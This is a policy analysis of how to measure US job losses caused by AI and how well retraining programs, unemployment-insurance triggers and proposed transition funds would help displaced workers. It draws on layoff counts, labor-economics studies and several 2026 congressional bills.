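AI's effect on jobs is unlikely to have fallen by four fifths in August and then grown sevenfold in November. A few large announcements can greatly change the monthly total of job cuts. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, the most in any month since at least 2012, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). Procter & Gamble, which is based in Ohio, said that month that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20–30%. Ohio's total rose from 1,380 cuts in November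 2025 to 15,790, so one company may well account for much of the rise.

Procter & Gamble also plans to make those cuts by 2030. CME Group warns that the count includes long-term plans in the month a company announces them. It therefore doesn't measure how many people lost their jobs that month. Some planned cuts may never happen, and others may come from not replacing people who leave.

The official figures for the same month don't show how many jobs were lost to AI. Employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added in November, when forecasters had expected a net gain of 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The net figure counts jobs added and cut for any reason.

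According to BLS data, US employers have laid off or discharged around 1.7 million people in a typical month in recent years, or almost 19 million over eleven months. Even if every AI-related cut in Challenger's count had already happened, AI would account for less than 1% of those layoffs and discharges. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor data company Lightcast, says in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that she doesn't see AI replacing workers en masse in the labor data.

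Optimists can also misuse the count to argue that AI is doing little harm. Announced cuts for all reasons fell 41% from the first eleven months of 2025 to the same period in 2026, but more than half of that fall came from government, where announced cuts dropped from nearly 300,000 to fewer than 24,000. Technology companies announced 16% more cuts than a year earlier, and insurers announced more than twice as many.

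The count is a useful record of what employers say about AI, but it can't show whether they are right. What they say has clearly changed. In November, consumer products companies and insurers, as well as technology firms, were citing AI.

### Comparing workers instead of asking for causes

Economists can compare jobs where AI can do much of the work with jobs where it can't, instead of asking employers why they cut jobs. If both kinds of job face the same economic conditions, and employment falls further in the first kind after AI arrives, AI is a plausible cause of the difference.

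The best-known US work of this kind comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. In a 2025 paper, they used monthly records from ADP, which runs payroll for many US employers, to compare more and less exposed occupations within the same company. This removes the effect of anything that affects all of a company's jobs equally, such as a fall in sales. In an August 2026 paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

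The 19% gap is good evidence that something has changed for young workers in exposed jobs, but it doesn't mean that AI has put 19% of them out of work. The gap can overstate the total number of jobs lost because it also widens when people switch from exposed jobs to other jobs. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten switch from the first group to the second. There are now 90 in exposed jobs and 110 in the others, a gap of 18%, and all 200 are still working.

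Higher interest rates are another possible cause. The Federal Reserve began raising rates sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and this may have hurt hiring in software more than in fields like nursing. Comparing jobs within one company doesn't fully rule this out, because a company can respond to higher rates by cutting its programmers first. Will Rinehart, in testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, suggests that AI has changed how people look for work, making it harder for employers to spot good applicants who have little experience. If so, AI would be hurting young workers by making it harder for them to get hired, rather than by doing their work.

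Studies from France and Canada help a little. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring had also fallen in Canadian jobs with little exposure to AI, so anyone who looked only at exposed jobs might easily have blamed AI for the decline.

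| Study | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, United States | Employment of workers aged 22 to 25, by AI exposure | 19% lower in the most exposed jobs |
| Banque de France | Permanent hiring of young people, by AI exposure | Larger fall in exposed jobs, but no discernible fall in total headcount |
| Statistics Canada | Hiring, by AI exposure | No broad evidence of a substantial effect; youth hiring also fell in less exposed jobs |

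The American and French results suggest that AI is making it harder for young people to get started in some occupations. Given the Canadian result, this is not settled, and the effect may not be equally large everywhere. None of the three results points to mass layoffs.

### Jobs that disappear without a layoff

Suppose 20% of a department's 1,000 staff leave each year, and the company used to replace all of them. After adopting AI it hires only 100 people a year:

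| | Staff at start | Leave | Join | Staff at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 900 |
| Year 2 | 900 | 180 | 100 | 820 |
| Year 3 | 820 | 164 | 100 | 756 |

After three years the department has lost almost a quarter of its jobs. It has laid off nobody, so it has filed no WARN notice, and the reduction appears in Challenger's count only if the company announces it. The people who lose out are mostly those the department would have hired, and neither they nor the company know who they are.

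In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum used résumés and job ads from about 285,000 US companies. They counted a company as an AI adopter if it had advertised for staff to build generative AI into its work. They found that from early 2023, the number of junior employees fell at adopters relative to other companies, mainly because adopters hired fewer of them rather than letting more go.

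The Clarity Act's count of unfilled posts would include some of these losses, but only if the employer said AI was the reason. A manager who asks for fewer new staff each year may never have recorded a reason.

### Predicting who will lose work

Several of the bills depend on knowing which workers are at risk before layoffs happen. The Workforce of the Future Act would limit its training to listed industries and occupations, and the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act would fund retraining for people likely to lose their jobs to automation.

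Attempts to trace job losses to AI usually start with AI exposure. In "GPTs are GPTs", Manning and his coauthors count a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. This is a reasonable definition of what AI could speed up, but it doesn't show how many workers employers will still need.

The same exposure score can accompany job losses or job gains, depending on demand. If AI lets each bookkeeper do 25% more work and customers want no more bookkeeping than before, employers need 20% fewer bookkeepers. If lower prices bring in 25% more business, employers need the same number, and if business grows by 40%, they need 12% more.

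Earlier predictions about automation varied widely with the method used. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Three years later, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the US figure at 9% by looking at the tasks individual workers do instead of treating everyone in an occupation alike. Both papers estimated what machines could technically do. The unemployment rate is 4% thirteen years after the first estimate.

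That record is a good reason not to treat a list of exposed occupations as a list of people who need retraining. The pattern may not hold for current AI, which can do far more kinds of work than the technology of 2013.

Lists by occupation also miss differences within an occupation. Rinehart notes that employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen for early-career workers but held steady for older ones. A training program for everyone in those occupations could spend most of its money on experienced staff whose jobs are fairly safe.

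The PREPARE Act's graded forecasts are the best answer in the six bills to the problem of tracing lost jobs to AI, because officials could see which forecasters had been right. The forecasts would help more if they separated workers by age or experience, which the bill doesn't require.

### What to ask employers, and what to work out from records

Employers can reliably report what they did. The retailer knows when it installed its AI system, what share of customer questions the system answers, how many support agents it had before and after, how many it laid off and how many it retrained. It could report all of this by occupation without deciding what caused any of it. Officials could check most of those answers against payroll records, which they can't do with an answer about motives.

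Employers would also give the cause of job losses under the Clarity Act and in the PREPARE Act's notice. Their answers might still be useful as a record of what employers say, but it would be a mistake to treat the total as the number of jobs lost to AI.

To estimate the effect of AI, statisticians need surveys of AI use to be linked to records of hiring, departures and pay, as Palagashvili urged Congress to require. They can then follow companies that adopted AI and similar companies that didn't, from before the adoption to well after it.

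A Danish study shows that surveys and official records can be combined to measure AI's effect on workers. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked survey answers from about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations to records of their pay and hours. Many of the workers used chatbots and said they saved time, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out all but very small average effects. Their surveys date from 2023 and 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of the AI systems of 2026. A government that repeated the study every year would see when the result changed.

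The American version would be harder, because most states' wage records don't include occupations. The method can also make AI look better for employment than it is, because when a company that uses AI takes customers from one that doesn't, the second company may lose jobs. As more companies adopt AI, fewer are left to compare them with, so it would be better to start soon.

Linked records also show only average effects. They might show that AI had cut support jobs by 10% at the companies that adopted it, but not which of the retailer's laid-off agents would still have a job without AI. So they couldn't settle individual claims under the Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program that the PREPARE Act would study.

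## Whether training helps displaced workers, and how fast it can grow

Most public job training in the United States has raised earnings only slightly. A few programs have done far better, but they are small, choose their trainees carefully and have proved hard to copy. GovAI asks how fast training can grow, and the courses that Congress could expand quickly are mostly not the ones with the best results.

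### The national trial of federal job training

In 2008 the Labor Department launched a randomized trial of its programs for adults and dislocated workers, which now operate under WIOA. The research firm Mathematica ran it in 28 local areas, which it picked at random so that the results would apply nationally. More than 34,000 job seekers took part, according to Mathematica, most of them joining in 2012. A lottery determined what each person could get from the programs:

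- basic services only, such as computers and job listings
- basic services plus more intensive help from staff, including skills assessments and one-on-one advice
- all of the above plus money for training.

Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* reports that help from staff raised earnings by about $3,300 over three years, or 7%, according to employment records. Participants' survey answers showed a larger gain of $7,100 over two and a half years. The meetings, workshops and assessments cost only about $115 more per person than the basic services alone.

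Offering training money as well as staff help didn't raise earnings any further. But this was a weak test of training, because many people trained without the money. Half of those offered the money took a course, but so did 41% of those offered only staff help, who used their own money or other funding. The offer therefore added only nine trainees per hundred people. If training had raised each extra trainee's pay by $2,000 a year, average pay across the whole group would have risen by only $180, too little for Mathematica to detect.

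Its best estimate is that the offer of training money cost society about $5,000 a person over 30 months, or roughly half that when calculated from employment records. Most of the cost came from lower earnings, especially early on, when more people were in class. A gain of just over $52 a quarter from the end of those 30 months until retirement would reverse the result, so training may have paid off eventually.

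But about one in five trainees in the group with training money dropped out of a course, and only 41% of those who trained for a particular occupation found a job in it.

### The average program and the best ones

Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* summarizes a review by David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at the company, of 56 randomized US studies. On average, offering someone a place in a training program raised their earnings by roughly $1,000 a year and cost about $13,000. Work Shift, a news outlet that covers education and work, puts the gain at $800. At either figure, the added earnings would take well over a decade to match the cost, although the government gets back more than half of its spending through taxes and lower benefit payments.

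Anthropic sells AI systems that may displace workers, so it has an interest in this debate. But Roodman and Massenkoff conclude that existing programs would probably fall short if AI displaced workers on a large scale, which is an inconvenient finding for the company.

*Sector programs* are the main exception. They train people for jobs in one high-demand industry and work closely with its employers. Year Up United, which serves young adults, teaches technical and workplace skills, then places trainees in six-month internships, often at large companies. In *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) linked records from 37 randomized trials to income tax data and found that Year Up raised earnings by $9,627 a year for people who joined its 2013–2014 trial.

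Year Up cost $28,290 per participant, according to Abt Global's *Building Back Better Opportunities for Young Adults and Businesses* (2021). That is more than twice the average cost in Roodman and Massenkoff's review, but participants' added earnings equal the program's cost in about three years.

The gains also seem to last. Chetty and colleagues used tax records to compare participants with similar people who never joined, and found that programs with large effects after two years still had them 10 to 15 years after enrollment. Most Year Up participants had changed jobs within five years, and those who had still earned $5,762 a year more than their comparison group. (Raj Chetty leads an organization that invests in training programs, so he has a stake in showing that some of them work.)

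Roodman and Massenkoff found that attempts to copy successful sector programs often failed. Even Year Up's results vary a lot by city and year. Chetty and colleagues estimate annual gains of $5,198 for people who enrolled in 2007, $12,000 for those who enrolled in 2017 and $9,077 for those who enrolled in 2022.

### Why some training works better

The best programs screen applicants for motivation and ability to benefit, which limits what Congress can learn from their trials. A program that had to accept all of the retailer's laid-off support agents might get much smaller gains than one that picked the most promising tenth. The screening doesn't bias the trials, because it comes before the lottery and both groups have passed it.

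Links to employers probably matter more. Chetty and colleagues found that programs had larger effects when they placed more trainees in jobs in the target industry. The same pattern held across cities and years within Year Up. This is only a correlation, and local job openings could explain it, because a city with many openings would make both placement and higher pay easier. But it fits the national trial, in which most people who trained for an occupation never worked in it.

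The length of a course also matters, because trainees give up pay while they study. If one of the retailer's agents, who earned about $41,600 a year, would otherwise have found a similar job after two months, a six-month course costs her four months' pay, or nearly $14,000. She would need about 14 years to make that up at the average gain of $1,000 a year, but less than a year and a half at Year Up's gain. If no jobs are available, she gives up little by studying, but she may not find a job afterwards either.

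### Training people who leave AI-exposed jobs

The most encouraging recent results come from ordinary WIOA courses. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) matched trainees with similar people who received only job search help. Among workers from occupations with high AI exposure, trainees earned about $1,000 more per quarter before 2020 and $3,000 more per quarter in 2022–2024. Most of the gain came from moving into less exposed occupations.

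A gain of $3,000 a quarter is $12,000 a year, which is hard to believe because it would make an ordinary WIOA course better than Year Up. Caseworkers help decide who gets training, and they may favor people who would have done well anyway. An August 2025 version of the paper by Hyman and colleagues also includes only people who had earnings in each of the three quarters before the program and the three after it, so it leaves out anyone who took a course and then couldn't find work.

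In the August version, Hyman and colleagues also found that training helped most when employers were short of workers. An earlier review of more than 200 evaluations worldwide suggested the opposite, that programs like these help more when jobs are scarce. If Hyman and colleagues are right, training would help least during the kind of mass displacement that GovAI worries about.

Jacobs and Canedy (2026) are much more pessimistic about WIOA in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* They examined about 23 million periods of participation, most of which involved no training. Where the records were good enough to tell, 45% of participants returned to the same industry and 27% to the same occupation. Apprenticeships had the best results. Without a comparison group, these figures don't show what WIOA achieved, but they do show that it seldom moves people into a different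 line of work.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is the closest precedent for a program that helps people according to why they lost their jobs. Congress created it in 1962 for workers who lost jobs to imports, and later extended it to those whose employers moved production abroad. It offered more than WIOA does. Besides paying for training, it gave trainees an income after their unemployment benefits ran out and helped with the costs of looking for work and moving.

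Each worker could apply for benefits only after the Labor Department had certified their group. The group, or a union, employer or state acting for it, had to petition the department. Investigators then checked whether trade had "contributed importantly" to the job losses, meaning it was an important cause but not necessarily the biggest one.

The law gave the department 40 days to decide on a petition. When Congress opened the program to service workers in 2009, petitions surged and many groups of workers waited far longer. In a typical year, fewer than half of the workers who qualified used the program.

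On 1 July 2022 the department lost its authority to certify new groups. People who had already qualified could still get help, but new petitions piled up without a decision. Someone who lost a job to imports the following month could still use WIOA, but not TAA's longer income support.

Linda Sánchez, a California Democrat, proposed reviving the program in March 2026. Her bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026), tries to fix the program's past problems. It would delete the word "importantly" from the eligibility test and let a single worker file a petition. The department could repay workers for courses they started while waiting for a decision. It could get workers' phone numbers and email addresses from employers and hire their peers to tell them about the program.

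The evidence on whether TAA helped is mixed. An evaluation for the Labor Department matched participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment benefits, and found that participants were still earning less in the fourth year. Only 37% of those who had trained were working in the occupation they had trained for. But *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) found that approval raised a worker's total earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, although the yearly gain had faded by the end. Hyman based this estimate on differences in how often investigators approved petitions, since workers had no control over which investigator handled their case.

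Hyman's method is more convincing because people who enroll in TAA may have worse prospects than those who go straight back to work, and matching can't fully correct for that. But his results apply mainly to borderline cases, which one investigator would have approved and another denied.

A version of TAA for AI would be harder to run. A trade investigator could ask a factory's customers whether they had switched to imports, but there is no similar outside check for AI. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2026) concludes that help for workers displaced by AI must be fast and avoid complicated approvals. That is a strong argument for using WIOA, which doesn't require proof of why a worker lost a job, and adding longer income support to it.

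### How many people the grants would reach

The Workforce of the Future Act's training grants total $90 million, or $87.75 million if the Labor Department keeps the full 2.5% it may reserve. The number of people this could train depends heavily on the kind of course:

| Cost per person | Basis for the cost | People trained |
|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | Average WIOA training voucher | 35,100 |
| $10,000 | A round-number assumption | 8,775 |
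| $13,000 | Average program in Roodman and Massenkoff's review | 6,750 |
| $28,290 | Year Up | About 3,100 |

Jacobs and Canedy cite figures of about 200,000 vouchers a year for $500 million, or about $2,500 per voucher. Vouchers are the cheapest option, but they often cover only part of a course's cost. The $13,000 figure is the best guide to the cost of a full program, so about 6,750 people is a reasonable estimate.

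That is about 3% of the number who get WIOA vouchers in a single year, and the grants would last three to five years. In its January 2024 survey, BLS counted 2.6 million people who had lost jobs in 2021–2023 because of closures, cutbacks or too little work, after holding those jobs for at least three years. The grants would reach about one in 400 of them.

*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, a paper Manning co-wrote, estimates that about 34.7 million workers are in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI, but that most of them have relatively good prospects of finding other work. It identifies 3.3 million who are both highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt. If a tenth of that smaller group lost their jobs and took a $13,000 course, the training would cost about $4.3 billion. WIOA's adult and dislocated worker programs together received about $2 billion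 in 2015.

### What could grow quickly

Congress could expand vouchers within months because they pay for places in existing courses. But the system lists more than 75,000 programs, and Jacobs and Canedy note that people choosing between them can't compare the programs' results. A rapid expansion would send many people to courses that nobody has shown to work. The tax credit in the AI Workforce Training Act could grow even faster, but it would cover only people who still have employers.

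Sector programs grow slowly. Three of the best-known are Year Up, Per Scholas and Project QUEST. Chetty and colleagues' records cover 84,124 participants in these programs outside the randomized trials between 2007 and 2023, or about 5,000 a year for all three combined. Work Shift reports that, according to Roodman and Massenkoff, programs can take years to build relationships with employers and learn to track which skills those employers need.

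More money wouldn't remove that limit. Year Up needs an internship for every trainee, and companies replacing junior staff with AI will presumably offer fewer internships, so the program could shrink just when demand for it rises. The American Enterprise Institute's *Expanding Economic Opportunities Through Evidence-Based Sector Training* (2023) suggests shorter routes into jobs as one way to reach thousands more people, but a shorter program may not produce the same gains.

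One-on-one help from staff is the most promising thing to expand first. Even at $200 a person, which allows for inflation since the national trial, $87.75 million would pay for help for nearly 440,000 people. The centers already exist, and new advisers can start much sooner than a new sector program can. Most of the bills' training money would go to courses instead.

Staff help might work less well in a crisis. If 100 people are competing for ten jobs, better advice may change who gets hired without adding any jobs. The trials can't rule this out for advice or training, because they compare participants with other job seekers and don't measure whether those others lose out.

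### What to train people for

AI makes it harder to choose a training course. Jacobs and Canedy count a move into less routine work as a success, which made sense for the automation of 2017–2023. But they point out that the same move can increase a worker's exposure to AI. A machine operator who retrained as a paralegal would have left a job exposed to robots for one exposed to language models.

The best evidence on training has the same problem. The programs in Roodman and Massenkoff's review prepared people for jobs such as welding, nursing assistance, and IT support, and IT support is now quite exposed to AI. A trial that began ten years ago can show that a program helped people get IT jobs, but not that there will be enough IT jobs in 2030.

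Health care looks like a safer choice, because much of the work is physical and patients want a person to do it. *Further Education During Unemployment* (2023) found that people who studied after losing a job gained mostly because they were more likely to be working. The gains seemed to come from moves into new industries, particularly health care. But many health care jobs that require only short training pay badly. Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate that around 40% of WIOA trainees go into low-wage support jobs such as nursing assistant.

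Displaced workers would ideally retrain for jobs that AI can't do, that pay well and that they can learn in six months, but there aren't many such jobs. The problem is worst for professionals, who may need years of retraining to get back to their old income, according to Work Shift's account of the review.

Chetty and colleagues found that Year Up participants kept most of their gains when they changed jobs, which offers some hope that the choice of occupation matters less than it seems. The participants must have acquired something more general than the skills for their first job, perhaps work experience and contacts, so Chetty and colleagues think the benefits may survive changes in the labor market. That is plausible, but AI could also remove the junior jobs in which people get that experience.

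The safest approach is to get hiring commitments from employers before a course begins. An employer's promise of 30 jobs next spring is a better guide for training than a government list of occupations. The promised jobs exist, though they may not last.

### Testing first or expanding now

The argument for pilots is that nobody knows whether most training works. Chetty and colleagues say fewer than 1% of the roughly 5,000 US job training programs have been through a randomized trial. Even Job Corps, a large federal program for young people, had essentially no effect in the evaluation that Work Shift describes. If Congress spent $4 billion without testing anything, it could easily fund courses that leave people no better off.

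Trials are slow, which is the argument against waiting for their results. The national trial began in 2008, and its 30-month results came out nearly a decade later, after Congress had replaced the law it was testing. Under the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act, the last reports on four-year pilots might not arrive until 2032, and the jobs those pilots trained people for could have changed completely by then.

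Tax records could shorten the wait. In their "digital twins" method, Chetty and colleagues use a machine learning model to predict what each trainee would have earned without the program, based on work history, age, home area and other details. They compare the prediction with what the trainee actually earned. Across the 37 trials, the method's estimates were about as accurate as those from the trials themselves. Officials could get a useful answer two years after people enrolled, without a lottery.

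However, the method has a margin of error of about $4,000 a year. It can easily distinguish Year Up from a useless course, but it can't do so for an average program that raises earnings by $1,000. This may not matter much if the aim is to find the few programs worth expanding.

Congress can expand training and test it at the same time. Roodman and Massenkoff recommend rapidly expanding one leading program for a particular group of workers and rigorously measuring the results. When a program has more applicants than places, it can choose among them by lottery, which gives researchers a fair comparison without delaying anyone's training. Congress could also require every grant-funded training provider to send its enrollment records to the Census Bureau, so researchers could check the results against tax data. That would cost very little and cover all the courses, not only the pilots.

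## Unemployment benefits, transition funds and workplace rights

None of the six bills would raise or extend unemployment benefits, though laid-off workers need an income while they retrain. GovAI says a fuller response would probably include stronger unemployment insurance, better measurement of AI's effects, labor policies that can grow or shrink with those effects, and plans for scenarios in which AI drastically changes the labor market.

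Mittal and Manning warn that Congress could waste money by overreacting to fears of job loss, or leave workers without support by preparing too little. For example, spending $4.3 billion to retrain 330,000 vulnerable workers would be largely a waste if most of them were going to keep their jobs anyway.

Some policies avoid much of this dilemma. A benefit that grows only when unemployment rises costs little extra if the job losses don't happen, whereas Congress has to pay for training places before it knows how many people will need them.

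### How unemployment insurance works, and whom it misses

Unemployment insurance is a joint federal and state program, funded mostly by taxes on employers. It pays people who lose a job through no fault of their own, for up to 26 weeks in most states, according to Sen. Bennet's office (2024). They must have earned enough over a recent period, usually about a year, and must keep looking for work. States typically aim to replace about half of lost wages, up to a weekly maximum.

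As with WIOA, the cause of the layoff doesn't matter. *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, argues for a stronger safety net because it would help people who lose a job "for any reason".

But most jobless people don't get the benefit. Andrew Stettner of the Century Foundation, another think tank, says in a release from Sen. Bennet's office that the core system covers only 3 in 10 of them. In Kentucky, Florida, North Carolina and Virginia, fewer than 13% received benefits in 2023, according to *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers*, from the National Employment Law Project (NELP), which campaigns for low-paid workers. Some of those who go without were never meant to qualify, such as people who quit without a good reason. Others have used up their weeks of benefits, and NELP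 complains that a growing number of states are cutting the number of weeks they offer.

New graduates usually haven't earned enough to qualify for unemployment benefits, and self-employed people generally aren't covered. The evidence of harm from AI is strongest for young people trying to start their careers, so the program misses many of the people most likely to need it.

Claiming unemployment benefits may also get harder. In November 2026 the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program National Minimum Weekly Work Search Requirements* proposed that states make claimants complete at least five job-search activities a week. The public has until about 9 January 2027 to comment.

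### Wyden's automatic trigger

An automatic trigger is a legal rule that expands help when an official statistic crosses a threshold, so Congress doesn't have to vote again. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress had to vote repeatedly, and Sen. Bennet's office says expanded benefits once lapsed when unemployment was nearly 10%.

The Extended Benefits program already works this way, but it can switch off too early. Under one of its tests, the share of workers claiming benefits must be at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. A state where that share stayed at 6% for three years would fail the test by the third year.

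Ron Wyden released the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act on 23 October 2026 with fellow Democrats Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren. Under the bill, unemployment benefits would last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). CBS News describes this as double the current length.

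Both reports probably understate how long benefits would last under the bill. It builds on one that Wyden and Bennet introduced in 2025, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). In the 2025 bill, the top threshold is also 8.5%, but the 52 weeks are *extended* benefits, which start after the regular 26 weeks run out. The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) also has a section on increasing the weeks of extended benefits, so the total is more likely to be 78 weeks.

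The full schedule for the 2025 bill is in Sen. Bennet's office's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025):

| Unemployment rate, averaged over three months | Extended weeks | Total with 26 regular weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5.5%, with no sharp national rise | 0 | 26 |
| At least 5.5%, or a national rate 0.5 points above its low for the past year | 13 | 39 |
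| At least 6.5% | 26 | 52 |
| At least 7.5% | 39 | 65 |
| At least 8.5% | 52 | 78 |

A state would also get the first 13 weeks if at least 5% of its labor force were receiving benefits. The federal government would pay the full cost of the extended weeks, instead of half as it does now.

One of the retailer's support agents earned $800 a week. Wyden's new bill would make states pay 75% of earlier earnings, up to a state maximum of at least two thirds of the state's average wage. If the maximum allowed it, she could claim $600 a week, or $15,600 over 26 weeks. If national unemployment then rose from 4% to 4.6%, she would get another 13 weeks under the 2025 schedule, because the rate would be more than half a point above its low for the year. If unemployment reached 8.5% while she was still out of work, she could claim for 78 weeks in total and receive up to $46,800.

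Nobody would have to decide whether AI had caused the rise in unemployment, which is the trigger's great advantage, but this also makes it insensitive to job losses in a few occupations. Half a percentage point of the US labor force is about 850,000 people. Employers had blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts by November 2026. If each cut had put someone out of work, and none of those people had found another job, unemployment would be less than 0.1 points higher.

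The unemployment-rate trigger could also miss slow job losses. If unemployment rose by 0.4 percentage points a year, it would go from 4% to 5.2% in three years without the trigger adding any extra weeks of benefits. The sponsors could fix this by also comparing the current rate with the rate several years earlier.

### Help for people outside the ordinary system

Wyden's bill would create a jobseeker's allowance for people whom unemployment insurance doesn't cover, including gig workers. The 2025 version would pay $250 a week, normally for 26 weeks, and new graduates could claim it. A graduate who couldn't find a first job would get up to $6,500, more than any of the six bills would guarantee.

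The bill would also pay "transition wages" to people who retrain after losing a job to technological change. Blake reports that these would last up to 26 extra weeks and that income support during retraining could last two years. Both could be true, because 26 weeks of regular benefits, 52 weeks of extended benefits and 26 weeks of transition wages add up to 104 weeks. Unlike the rest of the bill, this part seems to require someone to decide who lost a job to technology, as does the adjustment program that the PREPARE Act would study.

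Another section concerns *short-time compensation*, which lets an employer cut everyone's hours instead of laying some people off, while the state makes up part of the lost pay. If the retailer cut the hours of 500 agents by a fifth instead of firing 100 of them, each would lose $160 a week and might get $120 back. The scheme would suit a temporary fall in sales better than a permanent loss of work to AI, though it would at least give the agents time to look for other jobs.

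The bill is unlikely to pass soon because it has no Republican sponsor and Republicans control the Senate Finance Committee. Wyden has proposed paying for worker assistance with a separate tax on data center operators and an end to several of their tax breaks. He argues in a white paper from the Senate Finance Committee (2026) that data centers don't need those breaks, since companies are building so many anyway. The Real Estate Roundtable, a property industry group, objects in *Roundtable Weekly* that the changes would single out data centers for "discriminatory tax penalties" while other investments kept the same breaks.

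### Warner's transition fund: who pays and who decides

In July 2026 Mark Warner proposed a fund for training and other help that would also get its money from data centers. *Bonus depreciation* is a tax break that lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in its first year of use. The U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026) would end it for AI data centers, so companies would have to spread the deduction over several years. Each year the Treasury would calculate how much extra revenue this raised and transfer that amount to the fund.

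The amount would depend heavily on whether data center spending kept growing, because the company would get the same deductions in the end, only later. Suppose companies bought $100 billion of qualifying equipment in the first year, paid tax at 21% and spread each deduction evenly over five years:

| Year | Extra revenue if spending stays at $100 billion | Extra revenue if spending grows 50% a year |
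|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16.8 billion | $16.8 billion |
| 2 | $12.6 billion | $21.0 billion |
| 3 | $8.4 billion | $27.3 billion |
| 4 | $4.2 billion | $36.8 billion |
| 5 | $0 | $50.9 billion |

Even the first year's $16.8 billion is about 15 times what states received for dislocated workers in fiscal year 2024. But the fund would grow with investment in AI, whereas Wyden's trigger is tied to job losses. If the AI boom ended in a crash, spending on data centers would collapse while companies kept claiming deductions for old equipment, so the fund could get nothing just as layoffs rose.

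The Labor Department could spend the money only to the extent that Congress allowed in its annual spending laws. Within that limit, the Secretary of Labor would make most decisions. A National Workforce Transition Board would publish a yearly strategy and recommend how much to spend on what, but it could only advise. The Secretary would head the board and appoint its outside members, a third each from business, from labor, and from government and education.

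The Secretary could use the fund for training vouchers, partnerships with employers, child care, health benefits and better data. States could get grants to add job titles, hours and locations to their wage records, which would fill a gap that Palagashvili and Rogers pointed out at the July hearing. Pilots could test *wage insurance*, which pays part of the difference when someone takes a lower-paid job.

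Workers wouldn't have to show that AI was the sole or main reason for their trouble. The Secretary would decide which groups came first using indicators such as benefit claims, wage losses and hiring trends, and the list of possible groups includes recent graduates who face a weak job market. This is a more practical answer to the attribution problem than most of the six bills offer. (The list also includes people in occupations exposed to "animation", presumably a slip for automation.)

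Employers could get grants to keep or redeploy staff whose jobs AI was changing. They would first have to sign an agreement with targets for keeping or redeploying those staff, and the government could take the money back if they broke it. The whole law would expire after five years, and data centers would then get their tax break back.

### Public jobs and plans for drastic change

Longer benefits help people who will eventually find similar work. If AI permanently removed a large share of jobs, 78 weeks of payments would mostly postpone the problem. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, argues that sweeping job displacement would also require other policies.

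A few Democrats have proposed that the government pay for jobs directly. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland introduced the Ready to Work Act in September 2026 to fund temporary paid jobs for the long-term unemployed, who number about 2 million (Brown, 2026, *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers*). In February, Brian Schatz of Hawaii was planning a bill that would tax AI companies' revenues and subsidize state and local governments to employ displaced workers (Axios, 2026, *Schatz plots AI jobs bills*). The bill would also pay for retraining, with a living stipend and health benefits.

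The number of public jobs could grow with need, and they would keep people working while they looked for permanent jobs. But they are hard to set up quickly, since someone has to find useful work and supervise it.

### Workers' say over how employers use AI

In spring 2026, 40 organizations, including the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, wrote to Congress about AI at work, and two more signed the letter later. In the letter, which appears in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), they warn that AI could expose workers to discrimination, invade their privacy and threaten their families' finances. They attribute part of the danger to "persistent power imbalances in the labor market that favor employers".

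The letter doesn't name any of the six bills or mention training. Its signers welcome bills to improve labor market data and bills on civil rights and workplace surveillance. Some signers, such as the American Federation of Teachers, also support bills on GovAI's list, so the letter is best read as a complaint about what data and training measures leave out.

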